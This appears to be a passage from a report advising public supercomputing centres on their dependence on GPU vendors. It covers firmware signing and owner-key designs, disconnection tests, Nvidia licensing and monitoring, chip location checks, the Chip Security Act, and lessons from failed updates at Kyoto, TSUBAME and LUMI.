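In the second step, if a particular command from the driver triggers the fault, the centre's programmers can also change the open kernel module so that the driver no longer sends that command. They should first ask whether Nvidia will still support a server with a modified driver.

Owners of Nvidia GPUs can depend on the company that sold them the card or server for firmware updates. In *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, a user found that their H100's VBIOS was too old for confidential computing, and the system could not detect the GPU with that mode on. The user was advised to contact the seller, then tried tools from HPE and Dell, but neither could read the card's firmware. In *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, another user with the same old version got a new one from the seller. Dell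 publishes GPU firmware for its servers on its support pages. For JUPITER, Eviden probably has this role, so it should be listed beside Nvidia in the "update" column for accelerator firmware. If a server maker goes out of business, its customers can lose access to firmware fixes that Nvidia still produces.

Installing the repair is comparatively quick. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists an update time of about 11 minutes for the GPU tray. After the power cycle, the management controller usually takes 3 minutes to come back, and sometimes 10. If the centre updates ten servers at a time and allows half an hour per batch, it can finish all hundred in five hours. But it could wait weeks for Nvidia to diagnose the fault and sign a repair, and nobody at the centre can shorten that wait.

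Besides Nvidia's own firmware, the same release includes firmware for other companies' parts in the server: power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, switches from Broadcom, retimers from Astera Labs, network adapters from Intel, and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. If the fault had been in a retimer's firmware, Nvidia might have needed Astera Labs to fix it before releasing an update.

The division of work is similar for AMD's accelerators. According to AMD (2026), the operator needs administrator rights on the server, access to its management controller and a connection to AMD's download site. AMD has to supply the firmware.

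### Designs that give the owner a key

An IBM white paper on firmware in shared hardware designs defines the firmware's owner as whoever installs the verification key. By this definition, the vendor is the first owner of every accelerator's firmware, because it installs its own key before the sale. It usually remains the owner afterwards, though several designs would change that.

Caliptra is a small security block that chip designers can build into their processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and its hardware design and firmware are open source. Caliptra can require both the vendor and the owner to sign the same firmware. The vendor's signature proves that the code is genuine, and the owner's proves that they have approved it. CHIPS Alliance (2024) describes the two checks as having equal weight, so neither party can put new firmware on the chip alone.

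A chip that requires the owner's signature as well as the vendor's protects against unwanted updates, including one that a government orders the vendor to make. An owner can already refuse an update by not installing it, but anyone with a management controller's password can override that refusal. If an attacker, or a vendor's engineer in a remote support session, uses the password to install firmware that the vendor has signed, an ordinary chip accepts it because it checks only the vendor's signature. Requiring the second signature doesn't help an owner whose vendor has stopped making updates, because the owner still can't produce the vendor's signature.

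The owner also needs a way to put its key on the chip. Two Nvidia engineers, Hillier and Zhang, wrote a proposal called Device Ownership Transfer for doing this. In the simplest version, the chip loses the key when the power goes off, and another trusted component has to reinstall it at every start. In a second version, the key stays on the chip, and changing it requires a second key that the owner keeps elsewhere. Owners who don't want to sign firmware can lock the chip so that nobody else can install a key.

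The proposal lets the owner choose the minimum firmware version, and resets that minimum to the vendor's baseline when the device changes hands. A public owner could then decide whether being able to return to an older version is worth the risk of an old security hole.

The other detail is that the vendor keeps a key that can erase the owner's, because a chip locked to a lost key is useless. Hillier and Zhang intend this override only for returns and repairs. But the command needs just the vendor's signature on a random number from the device, so an owner should ask whether it works over a remote connection. Vendors may let owners switch the override off but don't have to, and an owner that does so and then loses its key may have to scrap the chip.

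OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, goes further in one respect because the chip's owner can write its application firmware as well as approve it. The chip checks that firmware with the owner's key. A new owner's key needs an endorsement from the chip's creator or the previous owner, according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*. But OpenTitan protects other hardware, and an owner could fully control the OpenTitan chip on a server's motherboard and still have GPUs in that server that accept only Nvidia's firmware.

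OpenBMC applies the same idea to the management controller. It is open-source, Linux-based firmware that can replace a server maker's own, and an owner can read it, repair it and build a new version. The server may not run that version, however, because a maker can use OpenBMC and still restrict the controller to files with the maker's signature. Nvidia's parts list for the DGX H100 includes a separate security component for the management controller, so a centre that wants to install its own build there would probably need Nvidia's agreement. A buyer should ask for a demonstration in which its own staff change one line of the code, build it and start the server with it.

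### Which accelerators have any of this

No accelerator that a public centre can buy today appears to accept the owner's key for its main firmware. The Caliptra specification lists commitments for chips that Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds, and for AMD's server products. Google and Microsoft don't sell these chips as parts for other organisations' supercomputers, and the AMD commitment doesn't name any accelerators.

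AMD is selling the MI430X, one of its new MI400 series accelerators, for "sovereign AI" and scientific computing. When it launched the series in July 2026, AMD (2026) listed secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs among the security features. Jon Peddie Research adds that the MI455X, a model for large AI data centres, has a root of trust in the silicon and supports a standard protocol for attestation. These features help an owner check that the firmware is AMD's. Neither source mentions a way for an owner to install a key, and the "sovereign AI" label is not evidence of one.

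Nvidia helped to found Caliptra and its engineers wrote the ownership proposal, so it clearly knows how to build such a chip. But that doesn't mean its products will include the design. CHIPS Alliance released version 2.1 of the hardware design only in October 2025. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, even with the manufacturers' active help. In *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis concluded from conversations with engineers that Microsoft and Google would require the design in the chips they buy. If so, public buyers may eventually get the hardware too, but they would still have to ask for the owner's signature to be switched on.

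### The vendor's case for signing alone

Vendors have good reasons to require signatures. Malware in firmware runs beneath the operating system, so it can survive a complete reinstallation and evade ordinary security tools. A shared machine is an attractive target, and hundreds of research groups run their own code on it. If one of them gains administrator access to a server, signed firmware limits how long the damage can last.

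Signatures also make fraud harder. A dishonest seller who could rewrite a cheap card's firmware could make it identify itself as an expensive one. Firmware also sets limits on voltage, power and temperature, and a mistake in those limits could destroy hardware worth millions of euros. The vendor might then have to prove that the owner's code was responsible before refusing a warranty claim.

These arguments support requiring the vendor's signature, but not making it the only one required. If the owner must sign too, the vendor's check still blocks malware and counterfeit firmware, and the vendor's safety limits stay unchanged. The vendor's better objection is that a second signature adds work and delay. Owners will lose keys, replacement boards will arrive with the wrong ones, and an urgent security repair may have to wait for an official's signature. A small centre with two administrators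 might reasonably decline the extra work, but an organisation such as EuroHPC, which owns many machines, could run one signing service for all of them.

If the vendor's signature is the only check, anyone who steals the signing key, or can compel the vendor to use it, can produce firmware that every customer's chips will accept. Petrie and Aarne propose enforcing AI agreements with firmware that would stop an accelerator unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its permission to run. A vendor could deliver such firmware through the same update process as any bug fix.

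The case against letting owners write accelerator firmware themselves is much stronger. Few public bodies have people who could do it, and those people would need confidential details of the chip as well as the source code. Nearly all public bodies would do better to ask for the power to approve each release and control the minimum version.

Until such accelerators are on sale, an owner can get part of the protection by controlling access to the chips. Its own staff should hold the only standing passwords to the management controllers and install only packages they have downloaded and tested. Unlike a second signature, these measures won't stop an intruder who obtains a password.

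## Check what depends on the vendor's servers

A machine's own software can still contact the vendor even if the vendor's engineers have no access to the management controllers. The operator should list every function that contacts the vendor's servers, cut the connection in a test, and record what stops working and when.

### The disconnection test

The best starting point for the list is the firewall's log of outgoing traffic, which should cover at least a month and include the management controllers' network. A month's log will miss most of the contact that software makes with its maker only during installation, after a restart, or once a year for licence renewal, so the operator also has to go through the installed software and ask each supplier. For each function, the list should give the address it contacts, what it sends, and what the supplier expects to happen if the server doesn't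 respond, so that the test can check that expectation.

A few servers are enough to begin with:

1. Choose at least one server of each kind, give them ordinary jobs and note how fast the jobs run.
2. Block all outgoing internet connections from these servers and their management controllers. Blocking only the addresses on the list would miss any that nobody knew about.
3. Confirm that the block works.
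4. Measure the jobs again after 30 minutes, after 25 hours and on the ninth day.
5. Before reconnecting, restart one server and reinstall another from local copies of its software.
6. Restore the connection, and record what recovers without help and what data the servers then upload.

The times in step 4 fall just after the deadlines in Nvidia's licence rules. The longest deadline is one week, so a test of exactly that length would end just as it expired.

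Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a firewall may block pings, the simplest network test, but still let web traffic through. A failed ping therefore doesn't show that the machine is disconnected. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page for its monitoring software suggests both a ping and a request to Nvidia's server for a web page that doesn't exist. If the web request quickly returns "404", the standard code for a missing page, the machine is still connected. In a disconnection test, the request should time out.

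The operator can later repeat the test on the whole machine during planned maintenance. The login nodes, storage and scheduler may have outside connections that the GPU servers lack.

### Which machines need a licence server

Most large scientific machines run jobs directly on their servers, without virtual machines, so they need no Nvidia licence server. According to the unofficial *NVIDIA Enterprise Licensing Guide*, buyers of Nvidia's AI Enterprise software need the company's licence system only if they use its "vGPU for Compute" drivers.

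Those drivers are for virtual machines (VMs), simulated computers that share one physical server. A centre might use VMs to offer a cloud-style service or to isolate users from one another. A virtual GPU (vGPU) gives a VM all or part of a physical GPU. Nvidia also licenses its virtual desktop and graphics products, so a centre that offers remote workstations beside its main machine should check those separately.

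A VM requests its licence when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. Nvidia's *Licensing*, the current documentation for AI Enterprise, gives two deadlines for VMs without a valid licence. An older Nvidia guide, for release 16 of the vGPU software, describes a slower decline.

| Situation | Full speed for | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Current software: a VM starts and gets no licence | 20 minutes | Computing falls to an idle level |
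| Current software: a licensed VM loses contact with Nvidia's cloud licence server | 7 days by default | Performance degrades until the VM gets a licence again |
| Current software: a licensed VM loses contact with an on-site licence server | A period the centre can set | Performance degrades until the VM gets a licence again |
| Release 16: a VM starts and gets no licence | 20 minutes | CUDA programs slow down, and after 24 hours CUDA stops |

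Full speed returns as soon as the VM gets a licence, so a lapse does no lasting damage to the machine.

The seven days may not apply to a VM that restarts. Such a VM has returned its licence, so during an outage it presumably counts as unlicensed and has only 20 minutes. A service that creates a new VM for each user session could lose most of its capacity in the first hour. If the centre uses VMs, the test therefore has to include restarting one. The operator can also read the licence's expiry time inside each VM with a standard Nvidia command. In Nvidia's sample output, the licence expires the next day, so the operator shouldn't assume seven days without checking.

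The licence server can run on site (the Delegated License Service) or be hosted by Nvidia (the Cloud License Service). The on-site server has no connection to Nvidia's licensing portal, so an administrator has to download licences from the portal and upload them by hand, according to VMware's guide to the system. Nvidia says that since release 15 of the vGPU software, a machine with no network connection can also use a licence file on its own disk.

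If Nvidia's cloud server stops renewing a licence today, the VMs will slow down next week. With a local server or file, the centre needs Nvidia only when it wants new licences or when the old ones expire. How soon they expire depends on the licence files. Nvidia changed its security policy for on-site licence files from release 3.4 of the licence system, so an operator should ask how long a file from the current release stays valid.

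A machine with no licence server may still need a paid licence. Nvidia includes AI Enterprise with its own Hopper servers, but owners of its Blackwell servers have to buy it separately, according to the unofficial guide. If that licence lapsed on a machine with no licence server, the owner would presumably lose support while the chips kept running at full speed. Programs from other companies, such as commercial engineering simulation packages, often have their own licence servers and need to be listed separately.

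### What Nvidia's monitoring service collects

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's free, optional monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent sends its readings to a service that Nvidia hosts, and the operator sees them on a web dashboard.

The agent's documentation, which Nvidia (2026) published with the code, lists what it monitors:

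- for each GPU, power, temperature, clock speed, memory, how busy it is, and error codes;
- for the server, the use of its processor, memory, disks and network;
- for the software, the versions of the driver and CUDA, the state of the fast internal network, and containers, which are the packages in which many users run their programs.

It also records details that identify the server. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Nvidia says in its launch post that it will also gather anonymous fault data from all its customers to train models that predict failures.

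None of this includes users' files or results. But the readings show when a large job starts, how many GPUs it uses and how long it runs, which could matter to a public agency with confidential work. An American company also holds them, so US authorities can demand them under the CLOUD Act.

A centre can use the agent without giving Nvidia any data. Nvidia's *Architecture* page lists export to a remote server as optional, and local monitoring tools can read the same measurements. One command in Nvidia's *Usage* guide deletes the agent's credentials and the addresses it reports to, after which it exports nothing until someone enrols it again. Another command makes the agent write to local files. A centre that stops exporting to Nvidia loses the company's dashboard, alerts and repair advice, which a small team may miss. Jobs should carry on as before during the disconnection test. The agent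 keeps readings in a local database, so the operator should check whether it uploads the missed days after reconnecting.

When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it said the software could read the state of a GPU but couldn't change it. The agent's source code is open, so the centre's programmers can check this. They would need to repeat the check after each update, since the agent runs with wide access to the server and a later version could do more. The safest course is to build the agent from code that staff have reviewed and turn off automatic updates.

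### How a location check works

Nvidia has also built software that estimates a chip's location. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story in The Standard, describes how the software times messages between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips. The user guide for Fleet Intelligence describes no such check. Customers assign their own machines to "compute zones", such as a country or a data centre, and Nvidia would have to rely on what they report.

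The timing method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the time between sending and receiving. In that time the signal has covered the distance twice, so:

distance ≤ speed of signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Frankfurt gets an answer from JUPITER in 4 milliseconds. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. Jülich is within that limit, at just under 200 kilometres from Frankfurt. Shenzhen is about 9,000 kilometres away, and an answer from there would take at least 90 milliseconds. Some links are faster than ordinary fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond,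 which raises the limit here to 600 kilometres.

Any delay increases the maximum distance at which the chip could be. If the chip needs 20 milliseconds to sign its answer, the total becomes 24 and the fibre limit grows to 2,400 kilometres, which takes in Istanbul. A crowded network has the same effect. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, so a slow answer from Jülich is not evidence of smuggling. An Nvidia official said the precision was comparable to that of other internet-based location services. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

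A smuggler can't make a signal arrive early but could try to have another computer near the server answer in the chip's place, which the signature is meant to prevent. Nvidia's method uses the GPU's confidential-computing features, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Those features include a secret key that stays inside the chip.

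### Attestation, online or on site

That kind of key also signs attestation reports. Fleet Intelligence can check daily, or whenever the customer asks, that each GPU runs the correct firmware. The agent sends the GPU's signed report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence can run this check only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so it could collect temperatures from JUPITER's Hopper chips but not verify their firmware.

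An auditor who uses the online service relies on Nvidia to judge its own firmware, and Nvidia learns which chips the auditor checked and when. If the connection fails, the checks stop. Ordinary jobs continue, but some confidential-computing systems release the key to a user's data only after a chip passes the check, so they cannot start new jobs while the service is unreachable.

The alternative is to make the comparison on the owner's own computer, which Nvidia's attestation tools also allow. The owner then chooses the random number that shows a report is fresh, keeps the results private and can repeat the check at will. But a local verifier still needs several things from Nvidia:

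- the root certificate, with which it confirms that a real Nvidia chip signed the report;
- the reference values for every firmware version in use;
- a current list of certificates that Nvidia has withdrawn, for example because a key leaked;
- the verification software itself, and updates to it for new chips.

Software that makes the comparison locally may still download the reference values and the list of withdrawn certificates each time it runs, so the operator should include this software in the disconnection test. The centre can save the reference values with each firmware package it keeps. The list of withdrawn certificates is harder to handle offline, because software using an old copy will accept a chip whose key leaked after the copy was saved. A centre that works offline has to decide how old a list it will tolerate.

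Local verification doesn't protect against a vendor that publishes misleading reference values, because it uses the same values as verification through the vendor's servers. But it makes it harder for a vendor to treat one customer differently, especially if several centres compare the values they hold.

### The Chip Security Act

So far, the owner of a machine without virtual GPUs can decline all of these connections. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, could change that for advanced AI chips outside the United States. Lawmakers introduced it to stop smuggling to China, but it covers exports to any foreign country.

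*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, as far as practicable and using techniques feasible at the time. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would count.

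The Commerce Department would choose among inspections, assurances from companies and location signals from the chips themselves. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists these options and calls the last the toughest. Depending on the choice, a public centre might get an occasional visit from someone who counts its GPUs or have to keep a permanent connection to the vendor.

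By November the bill was one of three on chip exports that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). His was the last approval they needed. The House text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, takes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*) and requires businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on it as early as that week. As of 9 December it was not yet law, and the tracking rules may differ from the committee's version.

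The argument for the bill is that an export licence is worth little if nobody can tell where the chip goes after the sale. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to build location tracking into chips already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

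Nvidia's own demonstrations support Foster's claim that a chip can report its rough location. They are weaker evidence that tracking would catch smugglers, because Nvidia's software is optional and a smuggler would not install it. A rule based on location signals would have to require that they be built into something the buyer can't remove, or treat a missing signal as suspicious. Treating a missing signal as suspicious would be awkward for a public centre that keeps its machine offline for security, because Nvidia couldn't tell that machine from a stolen one. Inspections would suit such a centre better, but Rehman points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits without saying they must be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

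Nvidia says its GPUs contain no kill switches, and it argued in 2025 that adding them would give hackers a way to attack. That is a serious objection to disabling chips remotely, but a much weaker one to verifying where they are. A location check produces a report, and someone then decides how to respond. Disabling a chip also requires firmware that can slow or stop it on command or when a permission runs out. The passage Rehman quotes is a call for verification only. Foster's original plan had both parts, and would also have prevented chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

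A location check can also let the vendor stop a chip if the chip has to receive an answer to keep working. Nvidia's virtual GPUs already work this way for commercial reasons, and Petrie and Aarne's proposal for renewable permission would do the same in firmware. An owner should ask the vendor, in writing, what the chip does if a location check fails and what it does if no answer arrives. The vendor belongs in the register's "inspect" column if the chip only sends a report, and also under "stop" if the chip slows down or stops.

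The committee's text also covers transfers within a foreign country, so a lawyer should check whether it would apply when EuroHPC passes an older machine to its host. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, says the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Nearly everyone who uses a shared machine does so remotely, so a European host might need American permission before it admits some of its users, depending on how the department writes the rule.

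## Manage updates and vendor maintenance

Every update and maintenance visit brings in more of the vendor's code, even if the machine's outgoing connections are blocked. Most of these changes are harmless and many are necessary, but a genuine update from a well-meaning vendor can still do great damage, as Kyoto University found in December 2021.

### Kyoto University's lost files

HPE supplied Kyoto's supercomputer and maintained the program that backed up its storage. One of the program's scripts deleted log files more than ten days old. HPE improved the script and, to make it easier to read, renamed a variable that the deletion command used.

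HPE then copied the new script over the old one while the old one was still running. Bash, the program that runs such scripts, reads them from disk piece by piece, so it switched partway through to the new text, which used a variable that the old text had never set. With that variable unset, the command deleted files in /LARGE0, the file system that held users' data, instead of old logs. HPE explained the error in a letter of apology, which The Stack quoted in translation.

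Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports the loss of about 77 terabytes, in 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups. The deletion ran for 43 hours, from 17:32 on 14 December to 12:43 on 16 December, and affected files that nobody had changed since 3 December.

The university could restore the files of ten groups. The backup was a mirror, a second file system that the program periodically made identical to the first. Wherever the program ran after the deletion, it removed the second copy too, according to a translation of the university's statement in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data Because Of Hewlett Packard Japan* (2021). About 28 terabytes had no usable backup, including about 8 terabytes of research data, according to RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research*. The 28 terabytes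 made up a little over a third of the lost volume but contained nearly three-quarters of the lost files.

HPE accepted "100% responsibility" and said it would do its best to compensate the users. *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University* (Mc Gowran, 2022) reports that HPE also promised to verify updates before applying them and to retrain its engineers. The university suspended backups until 31 January 2022. According to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, the replacement program has no deletion step in the part that failed, and the mirror now keeps deleted files for about a week. The university advised users to copy important files to another system.

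The mistake was in how the new script was installed. A signature check would not have prevented the loss, because the script came from HPE. Testing the script alone might not have prevented it either, because the script was probably sound and would have worked the next time it started. A trial therefore has to copy the whole installation procedure on a test system that is running its usual tasks. Storage also needs a backup that the update cannot reach, and an alarm for sudden falls in the amount of stored data, which at Kyoto was shrinking by nearly 2 terabytes an hour.

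### Accepting an update

The operator can use the same procedure for firmware, drivers and management software:

1. Download the package through the host's own account with the vendor, and keep a copy.
2. Check the package's signature against a key obtained earlier, not one that came with the package. The accelerator checks only its own firmware, so somebody has to check the software on the host.
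3. Read the release notes for security fixes, known faults, any rise in the minimum version, and the other versions that the update needs. AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026), for example, lists firmware and drivers that have to match its GPU software.
4. Write down how to go back, and try it on one server.
5. Install the update on a trial group, following the steps planned for the whole machine, and run real jobs there for several days.
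6. Extend it in stages, with a pause after each one.
7. Record who approved the update, who installed it, on which servers and when, with the versions before and after.

Staff at TSUBAME4.0, a supercomputer at the Institute of Science Tokyo, needed the fourth step twice in 2026. In April, certain jobs put GPUs into an error state, and rerunning such a job could disable GPUs on many servers. The staff suspected the driver and replaced version 590.48.01 with the older 580.105.08 on 8 April. They later refunded more than 200 jobs, according to TSUBAME's *Issue causing GPUs to become unavailable during specific workloads* (2026). After the change, some programs built with the newer CUDA libraries might need rebuilding.

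The staff updated the driver again during a five-day shutdown that ended on 4 September, and GPUs on several servers began to fail. TSUBAME's *Emergency Maintainance of Compute Nodes* (2026) describes the rollback, which took place three days later. No new jobs could start from 10:35, any job still running at 15:00 ended early, and the work finished at about 18:40. Because the staff could return to an earlier driver, the two bad drivers caused a few days of disruption.

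### How many servers to test

Suppose an update causes a fault on 5 per cent of servers. Each server in the trial then has a 95 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong. The chance that at least one of *n* servers reveals the fault is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 20 servers this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 60 it is about 95 per cent. Rarer faults need larger trials:

| Servers in the trial | Chance of catching a fault on 5% of servers | Chance of catching a fault on 1% of servers |
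|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | Almost certain | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, the number of servers a trial needs for a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault is three divided by the share of servers affected. A small centre's chance of catching a fault is slightly better than the table shows, because its trial covers a larger share of the machine. If an update would make exactly 5 of a centre's 100 servers fail, a trial on 20 servers chosen at random has a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

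The formula assumes that the servers are independent. Servers in one rack may not be, since they often share a delivery batch, a power supply and a cooling loop. In the extreme case, the fault affects every server in 5 per cent of the racks and none in the others. A trial of 20 servers in a single rack would then have a 5 per cent chance of catching it. Testing one server from each of 20 racks brings the chance back to about 64 per cent.

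The formula also assumes that an affected server will show the fault during the trial. TSUBAME's April fault appeared only with certain jobs, so a trial without those jobs could have missed it even if every server was included. A fault can also depend on the size of a job. After a January 2026 update to LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, one user's fluid simulation still ran correctly on a single GPU server but produced invalid numbers at the first step on two or more, according to a question in Richardson, Antao and Lust (2026), *LUMI Update Webinar (February 11, 2026)*.

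Trial servers should therefore come from different racks and delivery batches. They should run real users' jobs, including some that run across the whole trial group. Users who volunteer could get free computing time to make up for the risk that their jobs fail.

### Why LUMI's users had to wait for HPE

An operator may also have to refuse an update it wants because another supplier's software isn't ready for it. LUMI, for example, is an HPE system with AMD GPUs. Its GPU programs use AMD's ROCm libraries, and each version of AMD's driver supports only a limited range of ROCm versions. Users can bring their own ROCm libraries in a container, but all users share one driver. Lust (2024), in *The HPE Cray Programming Environment*, explains that upgrading is easier on a workstation, where the upgrade has to suit only one person, than on a supercomputer, where it has to work with everybody's software.

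LUMI's GPU driver is tied to HPE's operating system, and HPE tests each release of its programming tools with only one or two versions of ROCm. The hardest part to match is MPI, the library that parts of a program on different servers use to exchange data. It must work with the driver, ROCm and HPE's network, so a change to any of them may require a new MPI library.

The table uses LUMI's update notes: *Changes after the update of October-November 2023* (2023), *Changes after the update of August-September 2024* (2024) and *Changes after the update of January 2026* (2026).

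| Date | Standard ROCm version | Versions the driver supports | What limited users |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 5.2.3 | 5.0 to 5.4 | A newer driver had to wait for HPE's next long-term release |
| September 2024 | 6.0.3 | 5.6 to 6.2 | HPE fully supported only one set of programming tools |
| January 2026 | 6.3.4 | 6.1 to 7.0 | HPE had no MPI library that worked with ROCm 7 |

Each new driver stopped supporting the version that had been standard until then. Users could still try older containers, but Richardson and colleagues warned that outside the supported range "anything can happen", including wrong results. These are worse than a crash because they can end up in a published paper before anyone notices.

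In January 2026 LUMI's driver could support ROCm 7.0, but programs that needed HPE's MPI to move data between GPUs could not use the new version. In February LUMI's staff expected HPE's 26.03 release to fix this. AMD's own library for communication between GPUs, which most AI programs use, also failed with ROCm 7.0 on LUMI's network. Although ROCm is open source, LUMI still had to wait for HPE to supply the missing library. By late August AMD had released ROCm 10.2.0.

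But HPE's timetable explains only part of the delay. In 2023 LUMI's staff chose not to be the first to install HPE's next release, because bugs in the installation procedure had slowed them down before. The upgrade to ROCm 6.3 was due to start on 25 August 2025, according to LUMI (2025). Ten days before that date, CSC, the Finnish centre that runs the machine, announced the upgrade's cancellation on its mailing list, *lumi-users*. The upgrade took place in January 2026. Pawsey, an Australian centre with a similar HPE machine, had installed a driver for the same ROCm version on 5 August 2025, according to its *August 2025 Software Update* (2025).

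LUMI's staff could not fully test either of the last two updates because their test system was not a complete copy of the machine. Both times they put every waiting GPU job on hold and asked users to try a small job first. They also warned that they could not compensate users for computing time wasted on failed jobs. The hold was sensible, but it moved much of the testing to the users. An owner with two main suppliers should ask them for a joint list of the versions they support together, with dates for the next ones.

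### How long a driver gets fixes

Nvidia divides its data-centre drivers into numbered series called branches. New-feature branches are for early adopters, production branches are for general use, and long-term support branches are for customers who don't want to change often. A long-term support branch gets bug fixes and critical security updates for three years, but only "on a reasonable effort basis", according to Nvidia's *Driver Lifecycle*. The end dates below come from Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*.

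| Branch | Type | End of support |
|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term support | June 2026 |
| R580 | Long-term support | June 2028 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 |
| R610 | New feature | August 2026 |

A machine planned to last five or six years will therefore be in use longer than any one branch is supported, so its operator needs to plan at least one change of branch. Choosing the newest branch can make that change urgent. In July 2026, Stanford's computer science cluster moved its newer GPUs to R610, which reached the end of its support the next month. The cluster's staff usually do such upgrades once a year, according to Stanford's *Cluster Upgrade (Summer 2026)* (2026), so unless they make an exception, those GPUs would run for most of a year without fixes.

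Older chips work with fewer driver branches. Many public machines use Nvidia's V100 accelerator, which belongs to the Volta generation launched in 2017. R580 is the last branch that supports Volta, according to Notebookcheck's report on Nvidia's notice. Driver fixes for Volta therefore end in June 2028, about eleven years after launch, which is a long support period for computer hardware.

Until then, a centre with both old and new GPUs has to test two drivers. *ARC System Changes* (2026) reports that Virginia Tech moved all its GPU servers to R595 in August 2026, except those with V100s. Stanford also kept its Volta cards on R580. A supported branch protects a machine only if somebody installs the fixes, and Stanford's cards were on release 580.82.07 even though Nvidia had published 580.167.08 in June.

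Volta chips will still work after June 2028, but Linux will keep changing. Newer Linux kernels removed a function that Nvidia's closed driver used to connect network cards directly to GPU memory. The replacement's licence doesn't allow closed drivers to use it, so the Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) planned to switch to Nvidia's open kernel modules. Volta's owners can't switch, because the open modules need a GPU System Processor (GSP), which Volta lacks. They may eventually have to freeze their version of Linux too, and would then also miss its security fixes.

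### What only paying customers get

Nvidia's data-centre drivers are free to download, including the long-term branches. Firmware is often harder to get. Access to Nvidia's DGX firmware portal normally comes with a support contract. In 2014 HP, HPE's predecessor, restricted some firmware for its ProLiant servers to customers with a warranty or support contract, though it kept management controller firmware free. Red Hat and SUSE, whose Linux versions run on JUPITER and LUMI, provide updates by subscription.

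A contract also pays for people who can diagnose a fault, but it may cover only the versions the vendor currently supports. After LUMI's update in September 2024, HPE fully supported only one set of programming tools. LUMI's staff warned users of older tools that the solution to most problems would be to upgrade.

Before renewing a contract, the owner should ask which downloads would stop if it lapsed, and whether those include security fixes. It should also check which employees can log in to the vendor's portal. If the only account belongs to a reseller or someone who has left, the centre could be unable to download firmware in an emergency. The purchase contract should state how long the vendor will provide support and how much notice it must give before ending it.

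### Updating late or updating blindly

Waiting for other centres to find the faults in an update is reasonable when it adds new features, but dangerous when it fixes a serious security flaw, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, firmware made by AMI that many manufacturers put in their servers' management controllers. An attacker who could reach a controller over the network could bypass its login and take control of the server. HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight Nvidia GPUs, was among the affected models. By June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had listed the flaw as one that attackers were already using.

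AMI had written a fix, but each server manufacturer had to build it into its own firmware before customers could install it. Meanwhile, operators could block connections from outside the management network to the controllers. Operators can often take such temporary measures without the vendor. TSUBAME's staff, for example, switched off a feature for sharing GPUs between programs until they had replaced the faulty driver.

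How quickly an operator should install a fix depends on who can reach the flaw and whether attackers are already using it. If any logged-in user can exploit a flaw in the GPU driver, the operator of a machine shared by hundreds of research groups should install the fix within days. If an attacker can reach the flaw only through a well-isolated management network, the fix can wait for a normal trial. If attackers are already using a flaw, the operator should block their access to it the same day, test the fix overnight on a few servers and install it on the rest the next day.

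Even a short trial of an update is worthwhile. Testing it on five independent servers gives only a 23 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects 5 per cent of the machine, but a 97 per cent chance of revealing one that affects half of it. In an emergency, it makes sense to risk the smaller fault, provided that the operator has a tested way to reverse the update.

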